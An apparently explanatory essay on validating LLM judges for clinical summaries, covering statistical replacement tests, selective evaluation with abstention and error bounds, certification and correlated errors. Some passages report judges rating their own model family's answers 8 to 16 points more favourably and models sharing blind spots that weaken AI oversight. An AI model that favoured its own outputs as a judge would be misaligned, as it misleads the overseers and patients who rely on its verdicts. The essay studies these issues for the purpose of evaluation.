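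More abstention would not necessarily have helped. The two judges that abstained most, the small models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, also agreed least with the physicians, and they abstained on easy questions nearly as often as on hard ones. Abstaining helps only when the judge would otherwise have been wrong, and Philipp and colleagues did not test whether this was the case. The physicians' own abstention rates also varied too widely to give the judges a single standard to copy. On the hardest questions, the middle half of physicians abstained between 7% and 41% of the time.

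### Equal agreement, different errors

Suppose two physicians review the same 100 draft summaries and disagree about ten, each time over whether to include a minor detail. An automated judge sides with each physician on five of those ten. It also passes five other drafts that both physicians flagged because they don't mention a medicine that was stopped. Every pair of raters agrees on 90 drafts, but only the judge has missed faults that could injure a patient.

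Replacing physicians with a judge also spreads errors further, because the judge's blind spot affects every draft in the hospital and not just the drafts one physician reads. A physician's colleagues may not share that physician's blind spot.

The German study may show errors that overall agreement hides. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with those that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them more favourably than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Despite its agreement with physicians, Gemini 3 Flash also rated answers from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash more favourably. Part of this could be accuracy rather than favouritism, because the comparison was with other judges, several of them much weaker, and not with the physicians.

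### A statistical test for replacement

Supporters of automated judging can accept these criticisms and ask for a proper test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide one that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 cases. In the hospital, it would begin by setting one physician aside and asking, draft by draft, whether the judge or that physician better matches the others. A tie counts for both. The judge beats the physician if, by more than chance would explain,

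judge's share > physician's share − ε

Each share is the proportion of drafts on which that rater does at least as well as the other, and ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. The test repeats this for every physician and corrects for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the physicians.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The results for individual criteria were less even. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On AI replies to queer teenagers who wanted emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on the same four of the ten criteria. Calderon and colleagues also cite a warning from Szymanski and colleagues that models may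 struggle with tasks that need specialist knowledge. A hospital would therefore have to test a model separately on each criterion in its rubric.

The allowance is harder to defend in medicine. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore more lenient in fields that need expert raters, where errors tend to matter most. The hospital would keep the savings while its patients bore the added risk.

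This problem is worse when faults are rare. Suppose three physicians who never err check 100 drafts, five of them faulty, and the judge approves all 100 without reading them. The judge does at least as well as any one physician on 95 drafts, and the physician does at least as well as the judge on all 100. Since 0.95 is above 1.00 − 0.20, the judge passes the test. The hospital would need to use the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

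A newer test handles this example better. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human verdicts for each case, replaces one with the judge's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with several raters. By default, the test lets disagreement grow by at most 10%. With the three perfect physicians, swapping in the judge that passes everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48, so the judge would fail. The test also works when different people rated different cases, as often happens with busy experts.

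Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets, but none of the datasets consisted of clinical notes. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting techniques for each judge raised this to 47%, though doing so gave each judge several attempts. High agreement among the human raters did not guarantee a pass, since every judge failed on one dataset where the raters' alpha was 0.90.

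The best evidence for the test comes from a set of photographs whose contents are known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So passing can correlate with accuracy, at least for recognising objects in pictures.

Both tests depend on the human raters in the comparison. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters to make the judge look good. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even a judge giving random verdicts starts to pass once human agreement falls below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. A company that reports a pass should therefore report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

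Even if the judge validly passes the test, that supports a weaker claim than the company is likely to make. Omar and colleagues replace one of three verdicts with the judge's, which leaves two people on the panel. In the hospital, the judge would be the only one to check most drafts closely.

### When two verdicts are both defensible

Experts may disagree because the rubric is vague. In the German study, the guidelines defined a correct answer and gave examples, and the ten physicians reached an alpha of 0.598 on correctness. They also rated each question's difficulty, without a definition, and alpha was only 0.208. Difficulty may be harder to agree on than correctness, so this comparison is only suggestive. A hospital could find out how much its own rubric contributes to disagreement by making it more specific, for example by requiring drafts to list every stopped medicine, and having the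 physicians rate the drafts again.

Some disagreement would probably remain. Suppose a patient was confused for one night after an operation and then recovered, and the draft summary doesn't mention it. One physician flags the draft because the family doctor should watch for a recurrence. Another passes it because a summary full of minor events is hard to use. Both verdicts are defensible, and neither physician has misread the rubric.

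*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines cases like this, where more than one rating can be correct. The usual practice of recording a single label for each case can make the worse judge look better. Suppose that four of ten drafts are sound, two are faulty, and four are debatable, like the one about the confused patient. The physicians have to choose one label for each draft, and they pass all four debatable ones.

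| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound drafts | passes all | passes all |
| Two faulty drafts | flags both | passes both |
| Four debatable drafts | flags all | passes all |
| Matches the physicians' single label | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Gives a defensible verdict | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A hospital that chose the judge with the highest agreement would buy Judge B, which misses every fault. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than one chosen by a method that allows several correct ratings.

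The hospital could instead let physicians mark every verdict they would accept. But if a physician accepts both verdicts on nearly every draft, nearly every judge will look perfect. Judge A's four debatable flags would also take up physicians' time. If the hospital wants short summaries, it should write that into the rubric, and those flags would then count as errors.

### When the majority is wrong

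Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories such as pass and flag, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. If two physicians overlook a dangerous combination of medicines and a third catches it, that judge agrees with the two who missed it. Omar and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation with two groups of raters who saw the cases differently. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel.

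A majority can also depend on one physician's rating. Outside the 200 core questions in the German study, two physicians rated each answer. They disagreed on 2,770 of those 18,000 answers, and a tenth physician's rating settled 2,537 of them, so about one label in seven depended on a casting vote. That physician also rated the other answers to the same questions, which turned 120 settled labels into ties. Philipp and colleagues excluded the 374 answers that ended up without a majority, 21 of them from the core questions, from every analysis that needed one. This is reasonable because there was no majority label to compare the judges with, but a judge's verdict on these answers would also be especially hard to trust.

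Reference texts can be wrong too. Bedi and colleagues found that some of the reference summaries in MedHELM contained facts from the patient's record that the tested models had never received. When they used an LLM judge to filter out the problematic summaries, the ranking of the models did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, although it relies on an automated judge to check the reference summaries.

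Experts can be imperfect and still be the best available standard. This seems right for questions of clinical judgement, such as whether a night of confusion is worth reporting. But whether the ward stopped the blood thinner is a matter of fact, and the medication record is a better standard for it than three physicians' opinions of the draft. A hospital that relies on a panel for every verdict gives up a better check for some of the most dangerous errors.

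### Who sets the standard

All ten physicians in the German study were also its coauthors. According to their listed affiliations, eight worked in neurology departments and one in paediatrics, while the flashcards were for an examination that covers all of medicine. Their verdicts may still be right, and they could abstain on questions outside their field. But a judge that agrees with this panel agrees mostly with neurologists, and a panel of surgeons or family doctors might have reached different verdicts.

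The people who write the rubric decide what counts as good. Bedi and colleagues observe that HealthBench's physicians reward exhaustive, cautious answers, which suits a chatbot that advises patients on its own but not an assistant that works alongside a clinician. At the hospital, ward physicians may want a summary that records everything they did, while the family doctor who has to act on it may want half a page. If only ward physicians label the calibration set, the judge won't be calibrated to the family doctor's needs.

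Patients usually take no part in these evaluations. In MedHELM, clinicians scored the clarity of answers to health questions, including how easy the language was to understand, although it is patients who need to understand them. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, four experts assessed the emotional support that AI systems gave to queer teenagers. Experts can recognise dangerous advice that a teenager might welcome, but they are less able to judge whether a reply would have made that teenager feel understood.

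The same division of labour would make sense in the hospital, with each group setting the standard for the criteria it can judge. A patient usually can't tell whether a dose is right, and a reassuring summary may be wrong. But a patient knows whether the instructions are clear enough to follow at home, and may be the only person who notices an error in the draft's account of what happened before admission.

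Omar and colleagues describe a suitable version of their test, which runs separately within each group of raters. The hospital could require the judge to pass in every group. The test needs at least three verdicts from each group on every case, so 100 summaries would require at least 300 verdicts from patients. Since patients can't normally read one another's records, the hospital would have to use invented or anonymised summaries, and no patient could say whether the history in those was correct.

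## What a statistical guarantee promises

Suppose the hospital has chosen its panel of physicians and accepts their verdicts as the reference standard. It must still decide how much to rely on the judge for next month's drafts, which no physician has labelled. A statistical guarantee is a claim that the judge's error on such drafts stays below a specified limit, with a specified probability, under specified conditions.

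Most published guarantees for automated judges depend on abstention. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough and passes the remaining cases to a stronger judge or a person. Researchers call this selective evaluation, and they call the share of cases that receive a verdict the coverage. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets out the method that much of the later work extends. Its judges compare two texts and predict which one people would prefer, but the method also works when the verdict is pass or flag, because the calculation uses only whether the judge and the experts agreed.

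### Measuring confidence

For each case, the method needs an estimate of how likely the experts are to agree with the judge. Jung and colleagues found that the two obvious choices, the probability the model assigns to its own verdict and the confidence it states when asked, were both far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement by 22 percentage points on average.

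Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, gives the model five examples of one person's preferences and has it predict that person's choice in the new case. It averages the predicted probabilities for five people, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. The average gap on AlpacaEval fell to about 10 points. Imitating real people accounts for little of that gain, since the gap was 11 points when the examples carried random labels. Real labels helped more on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, where the gap was 20 points for the model's own probabilities, 8 with random labels and 4 with real ones.

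If the confidence score is poor at separating good verdicts from bad ones, the guarantee still holds, but the judge abstains more often.

### Setting the threshold

The hospital's physicians next label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of drafts the judge will see. For any confidence threshold, the hospital counts the n cases at or above it and the k cases among them in which the judge and the physicians disagree. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound instead:

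upper bound = the largest rate R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

This is the highest true disagreement rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still have probability at least δ. Statisticians call it the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

Suppose the hospital tolerates disagreement in up to 10% of verdicts and sets δ at 0.1. Of 200 cases above the threshold, the judge and the physicians disagree on 12, or 6%. If the true rate were 10%, 12 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time. The upper bound on the true rate is 8.8%, so the threshold meets the target. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, still below 10%, but a true rate of 10% would produce 16 or fewer about one time in five. The bound is then about 11%, so the threshold fails. The hospital could accept at most 14 disagreements in 200 cases.

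A hospital that tried many thresholds and kept whichever passed would give itself many chances to be lucky. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold, work downward in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. An invented calibration set of 500 drafts might give these results:

| Confidence threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
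|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | passes |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | passes |
| 0.80 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | passes |
| 0.75 | 240 | 20 | 8.3% | 11.1% | fails, stop |

The hospital would use 0.80, and the judge would give a verdict on about 40% of drafts. The stopping rule works because the hospital can only end up with a bad threshold if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and that single test goes wrong with probability at most δ. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test stricter and lowers coverage.

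If the target is 10% and δ is 0.1, the hospital has to start the sequence at a threshold with at least 22 cases above it. With fewer cases, even a perfect record fails.

### Two different probabilities

The finished guarantee has two parts:

P(judge agrees with experts | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here λ is the chosen threshold, and α is the tolerated error rate for verdicts. At α = 0.1, the guarantee allows up to one verdict in ten to differ from the physicians'. The other number, δ, is the tolerated chance that the calibration set produces a threshold that exceeds this error rate. An unusually easy calibration set can make the judge look better than it is, and the threshold is then too low for every draft until someone recalibrates. If 50 hospitals each calibrated a judge with α and δ both set to 0.1, up to five of them on average would have a judge that disagreed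 with their physicians more than 10% of the time, and their calibration results would not show it.

The value of δ also applies only if the hospital calibrates one judge. If it tried five judges that were all slightly too weak, each with its own calibration set, the chance that at least one passed could reach 41%.

### The cascade

Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge model, send the cases it abstains on to a better one, and send what remains to the best. They calibrate each judge only on cases that the earlier judges abstained on. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, they divide it among the judges, so with three judges and δ = 0.1 each gets 0.033. If each judge's disagreement rate is below α, the whole cascade's rate is too, because it is a weighted average of the judges' rates.

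The experiments used a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, models from 2023 and 2024 that current ones far surpass. The experiment on TL;DR summaries used 500 calibration cases, a 90% agreement target and δ = 0.1, and was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, never abstains | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, abstains below 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
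| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold set from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

In the third row, a threshold that just met the target on the calibration set met it on new cases less than half the time, which is why the upper bound matters.

On real users' conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people in about 78% of cases. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade covered 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of splits. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. On Auto-J, a smaller test that also allows ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people in 63.2% of cases, and the cascade covered 42.6% of cases with a target of 80%.

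The savings depend on how the cascade measures confidence. With one simulated annotator, the chatbot cascade cost about a third less than running GPT-4-turbo once on every case. With five, it cost nearly three times as much as the GPT-4-turbo run, for about two more points of coverage.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would abstain on discharge summaries. The guarantee still applies to a current model, because the proof does not depend on which model is judging. A weak judge can meet the same target as a strong one if it abstains often enough.

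### How many clean cases are enough

A special case of the binomial bound is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose physicians check n of the drafts that the judge passed and find no faults. If the true fault rate among passed drafts were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate under 5% with 95% confidence, the hospital needs n large enough that a clean record would be this unlikely at a rate of 5%:

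0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

Claiming with 95% confidence that an error rate is under 5% requires 59 checked cases without an error. A claim of under 1% requires 299 such cases, and a claim of under 0.1% requires 2,995. The required number is roughly three divided by the limit.

One fault among the 59 cases invalidates the claim. A plan that allows one fault needs 93 cases, but the hospital has to choose that plan beforehand. If it kept adding cases after each fault until it could pass, it would give itself extra chances.

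For the hospital, a limit of 5% is almost useless, because 5% of its drafts are faulty before any judge reads them. A limit of 2% would show that passed drafts are safer than unjudged ones, and it can be established with 149 clean cases in a row. But 1.1% of the drafts the hospital's judge passes are faulty, so a run of 149 clean cases would occur only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of establishing the 2% limit, the hospital would need a test that allows some faults and a sample of roughly 1,250 passed drafts. At ten minutes each, physicians would spend about 200 hours reviewing them.

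### Choosing among many drafts

*Trust or Escalate* covers a choice between two texts, but a drafting system could write ten versions of each summary and have the judge pick one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that confidence is less reliable with more candidates because the model spreads its probability over more options. They compared agreement at pairs of confidence thresholds, where the stricter threshold should give higher agreement. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among summaries, the order was wrong for 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. Random order would give about 50%.

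The method first makes a shortlist by conformal prediction, which turns any model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases and allows the shortlist to miss the experts' favourite 10% of the time. For each case, the hospital notes where the judge ranked the experts' favourite. It then sorts these ranks from best to worst and takes the 90th. If that rank is 3, every future shortlist consists of the judge's top three. When the favourite's rank in a new case is sorted with the other 99, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions, so it is within the first 90 at least 90% of the time.

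The judge then picks one draft from the shortlist, or abstains if the leading draft's margin over the others is too small. The hospital sets the required margin with the same binomial bound and stopping rule as before. If the shortlist misses the favourite with probability at most α and the final pick is wrong with probability at most ε, agreement is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). With both tolerances at 10%, agreement is at least 81%.

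This combined guarantee requires the extra assumption that the shortlist doesn't miss more often when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues checked this on their data, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Conformal prediction's guarantee is also weaker than the binomial bound's. Its 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, and the rate for the set it actually drew may be lower.

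With ten candidates and an 81% target, the two-step method with the model GPT-OSS-120B covered 64% to 72% of cases across four datasets and met the target in at least 95% of splits. A one-step version with the same confidence measure covered 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits. These results are hard to accept as they stand. The stopping rule's guarantee holds even when confidence ranks cases poorly, so the one-step version should have abstained more instead of missing its target so often. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, the original one-step method reportedly exceeded 81% agreement in 53.8% of splits, but its average was 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so at most about a third of splits could have exceeded 81%. A shortlist is a sensible way to raise coverage, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

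### Looking things up before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because a case is debatable or because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) deals with missing facts. Its judge decides whether an answer to a general knowledge question is correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web and runs the judge again with the top three results added. The judge abstains only if it is still uncertain, and each attempt has its own threshold. In the hospital, the equivalent would be to search the medication record before sending a draft to a physician.

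With a tolerated error of 20%, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82% for the judge Qwen3-8B on a set of real search queries, and from 40% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need several facts. The search results made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold guards against relying on those verdicts.

A tolerance of 20% is high for medicine, and coverage fell sharply at stricter levels. At 5%, the highest coverage in any of the 32 combinations of judge, judged model and question set was 21%, and many were at or near zero. The judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Coverage was also generally lower when the answers came from a stronger model, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

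Badshah and colleagues also measured how a firmer guarantee affects coverage. For Qwen3-8B on the questions that need several facts, with a 15% tolerance, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced coverage from 49% to 37%. With δ at 0.05, using 200 calibration cases instead of 1,000 reduced coverage from 49% to 25%, while using 1,500 raised it only to 53%.

The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in their main results the system searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. That search needs a Bonferroni correction, which they apply only in a separate, more conservative version. The observed error rates stayed at or below the target on average, but this is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

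### Limiting a known bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a different guarantee, which limits how far an irrelevant change is likely to move a judge's scores. They alter something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and measure how much the scores shift. They then pull all scores toward a central value and add random noise, so that the probability of such a change moving the scores by more than a limit τ is at most δ.

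The noise contributes less than the description suggests. The theorem sets a maximum amount of noise and holds for any smaller amount, however close to zero. The limit is achievable because the measured shift is small or because the scores have been pulled together. If the hospital moved every score halfway toward the middle, a formatting change that used to lower a draft's score by one point would lower it by half a point. But the gap between a good draft and a bad one would also halve, so the formatting change could reverse their order as easily as before.

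On a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. It is unclear how strict the guarantee was, because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in its summary and 0.05 in its experimental settings. Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the batch of answers they tested, and only changes whose effects are no larger than those they measured. It also doesn't address whether the original scores were correct.

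### Certifying the judged system

The hospital may want a guarantee about the drafting system instead of the judge, for example that fewer than 10% of the system's drafts are faulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test such a claim with an imperfect judge. Physicians label a small random sample of drafts to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the judge labels a much larger sample. The test then converts the limit on faults into a limit on flags, using the formula that links the fault rate to the flag rate. For the hospital's judge, a 10% limit on faults becomes a 12.5% limit on flags.

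The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, most of which comes from the small human sample. If physicians label 200 random drafts, about 10 will be faulty and 190 sound. Limiting the risk of wrong certification to 5% then requires a margin of about 3.2 percentage points, so the hospital can certify the system only if the judge flags fewer than 9.3% of drafts. The judge flags 8.75%, so the system narrowly passes.

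The result could differ with other random samples. The hospital's drafting system, whose true fault rate is 5%, would pass about 60% of the time. If the hospital used only the 200 human verdicts, the system would pass about 80% of the time. Using the judge makes the test worse here because the hospital has to estimate the judge's sensitivity from only ten faulty drafts.

Feng and colleagues prove when a judge improves on the human sample alone. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, b for the true fault rate and α for the limit, the condition for large samples is:

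(Se + Sp − 1)² > [α² × Se(1 − Se)/b + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − b)] / [b(1 − b)]

The hospital's judge does not meet the condition, because the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 1.53. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would meet it, with 0.88 on the left and 0.38 on the right. The hospital can calculate both sides from a pilot sample before deciding whether to use the judge for this purpose.

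Feng and colleagues claim in their summary to strictly control the risk of wrong certification, but their theorem lets the risk exceed the chosen 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. This is because the proof approximates counts with a normal distribution. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds then. Ten faulty drafts are few enough for this to matter. The paper's experiments used toxic comments and chatbot safety data, and the systems being judged were small models.

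### How many expert labels a judge can save

Angelopoulos and colleagues published another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It takes the judge's flag rate over all outputs and corrects it by the average difference between the experts' and the judge's verdicts in a random labelled sample. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity separately. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, it usually needed less labelled data than their own test, but they prefer their test because it shows what kind of errors a judge makes.

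In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The hospital's figures show where the limit comes from. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the best version of prediction-powered inference needs this share of the original labels:

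labels with the judge / labels without it = 1 − r²

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If 5% of drafts are faulty, and a judge catches them all but wrongly flags an equal number of sound drafts, the judge errs as often as the drafting system does. Its r² is 0.47, so it saves 47% of the labels. A judge that made the same number of errors by missing faults would save fewer.

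The hospital's judge assesses 94.25% of drafts correctly, while the drafting system gets 95% right, so the limit applies. The judge's r² is about 0.33, which means that 200 expert labels with its help estimate the fault rate about as precisely as 300 without it. This improves on the correction by Lee and colleagues, under which the same judge made the estimate less precise, but the judge is still far from replacing the experts.

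A judge that is more accurate than the system it judges can save more, but such a judge may not exist for the newest models. A hospital could pair an older drafting system with a newer judge. But if only 5% of drafts are faulty, the limit still applies unless the judge is right more than 95% of the time, and a better drafting system would raise that threshold.

The limit applies to the labels needed to estimate an overall rate. It doesn't apply to selective evaluation, where the hospital labels perhaps 500 drafts and then receives verdicts on thousands of others. Those verdicts still save physicians' time as long as the calibration remains valid.

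### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. The binomial bound treats both as random draws from one population. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means the order of the cases carries no information. If the hospital opens a children's ward, or the drafting company updates its model, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies to the old threshold.

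A system can still meet its target when the conditions behind its guarantee are broken. Jung and colleagues calibrated their chatbot cascade on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from others. It met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when most of the top results had changed, and the error rates stayed below the target. Both results are encouraging, but a new kind of patient would be a bigger change than either test involved, since the conversations in the first came from one platform and the second reused the same questions.

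The reliable response is to recalibrate, which Badshah and colleagues say is necessary after any change to the task, the judge or the judged model. At ten minutes per summary, 500 new labels take about 83 hours, so the hospital would need more than 330 hours a year for a drafting system that changes every quarter. Between calibrations, physicians could read 59 randomly chosen drafts that the judge passed each month, which takes about ten hours. If the fault rate among passed drafts had risen to 5%, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, but they would often miss a smaller rise.

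### Groups within the average

A judge can meet a 90% target for agreement with physicians by agreeing on 95% of drafts for 80% of patients and on 70% of drafts for the other 20%. The guarantee holds in full, but the judge is wrong on three in ten drafts for the smaller group. These might be patients with rare diseases or with records partly in another language.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each group it is concerned about. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating a system's overall performance, and its extension allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output. Separate calibration requires labels for each group. For ten wards to meet a 10% target with a joint δ of 0.1, each ward's test has to use δ = 0.01. Even with no errors, every ward then needs 44 labelled cases above the threshold, compared with 22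 for the hospital as a whole.

Some groups are too small for a useful guarantee. If the hospital discharges 30 dialysis patients a year and physicians find no errors in the judge's verdicts on them, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is still 9.5%. For such patients, it would be simpler to have a physician check every draft. Separate calibration for each group also protects only the groups that someone thought to define.

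### The cases left for people

A guarantee for selective evaluation applies only to the cases the judge decides, and it sets no minimum for coverage, the share of cases decided. A judge that abstained on every case would therefore satisfy it. If the hospital's coverage matched the 55.7% that Jung and colleagues obtained on summaries, 4,430 of its 10,000 drafts would go to physicians because the judge abstained. Under the original arrangement, physicians checked the 875 drafts that the judge flagged. At ten minutes each, the abstentions alone would take about 740 hours.

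Those drafts would also be harder than average. Jung and colleagues had three to five people annotate each of 600 chatbot comparisons. When the cascade gave a verdict, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 82% when it abstained. This is a good sign for the confidence score, because it picked out cases that people also found debatable. But it also means that the experts' verdicts are least dependable on the cases they receive.

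The hospital can raise coverage with a stronger judge, a search step, more calibration cases or a higher tolerance. The first three require money or physicians' time, and a higher tolerance means more wrong verdicts.

### Which errors count

The basic guarantee counts every disagreement equally. Passing a draft that omits a stopped blood thinner counts the same as flagging a sound draft over its wording. When faults are rare, this makes the guarantee very easy to satisfy. A judge that passed every draft with full confidence would disagree with the physicians only on the 5% they found faulty. With 200 calibration cases and a 10% target, it would meet the guarantee about nine times in ten, at 100% coverage.

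The hospital can avoid this by asking for a narrower guarantee. It could limit the share of passed drafts that are faulty, as in the calculation with 1,250 drafts. Or it could limit the share of faulty drafts that the judge passes, which requires a calibration set of faulty drafts. To show that this share is below 5%, the hospital needs 59 faulty drafts, and the judge must catch them all. At a base rate of 5%, physicians would have to read about 1,180 drafts to find that many. They could insert faults instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to inserted faults.

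Errors can also carry different weights. Conformal risk control, which Badshah and colleagues mention as an extension of conformal prediction, limits the average of any chosen loss instead of the number of errors. The hospital might count a missed dangerous omission as 1 and an unnecessary flag as 0.02. Physicians would then have to grade the severity of each error and agree on the weights. As in conformal prediction, the standard guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Weighting doesn't make rare events easier to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one passed draft in a thousand contains a dangerous error, the hospital would still have to check 2,995 passed drafts and find no dangerous errors.

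### Agreement is not correctness

The calculations take the calibration labels as given. In *Trust or Escalate*, the label is the choice of most annotators, even if the vote was close. One example in the paper counts as a success because the judge matched the choice of 60% of annotators.

In the main experiments of Badshah and colleagues, the labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. The labelling method strongly affected the results. For one judge with a 15% tolerance, coverage on the set of real search queries was 56% with the model's labels and zero when a correct answer had to match the reference word for word. The bound held in both cases, but it limited disagreement with the model's labels in the first and with exact matching in the second.

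Feng and colleagues make the same point about certificates, which carry over any bias in the human labels, and warn against relying on a certificate alone where the stakes are high. Adding calibration cases only measures agreement with similarly biased labels more precisely, so reducing the bias requires better labels, which take more time per case. Physicians could check each calibration draft against the medication record, or settle disagreements by discussion instead of by vote. If that doubled the time per draft, the same 83 hours would produce 250 labels instead of 500, and the judge would probably have to abstain more often to meet the same target.

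## Failures that agreement figures do not show

Suppose two of a patient's medicines interact, but the hospital's drafting system lacks that information and its draft tells the family doctor to continue both. A judge that lacks the same information will pass the draft. If its confidence is high, a confidence threshold won't send the draft to a physician.

Two models have correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. In the MedJUDGE review, Li and colleagues use the term "shared ignorance" for errors that arise because both models have the same gaps in their training data. They expect the worst gaps to concern rare diseases and patients whom medical texts seldom describe. They also warn that training the drafting system on a judge's scores will reinforce the faults that the judge misses.

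According to the review, agreement figures don't reveal shared ignorance. That is true of agreement between the judge and the drafting system, or between two judges. But physicians who know about the interaction will mark the draft as faulty, and the judge's measured sensitivity will fall. The problem remains hidden if the company measured sensitivity on another system's drafts or on faults that testers inserted, because a judge could catch 80% of those faults and far fewer of the ones this drafting system makes on its own. To measure how many of those the judge catches, the hospital needs physicians to look for faults in the system's own drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts.

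### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models answering 14,042. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across pairs, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%.

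Some overlap in mistakes is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the overlap was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

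Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a simulated judge, which marked an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

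Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a judge that reads a full answer does better than one that only compares choices. They used nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with answer options and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely it resembled each judge. The researchers measured resemblance with a statistic similar to kappa that defines chance agreement as the level two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

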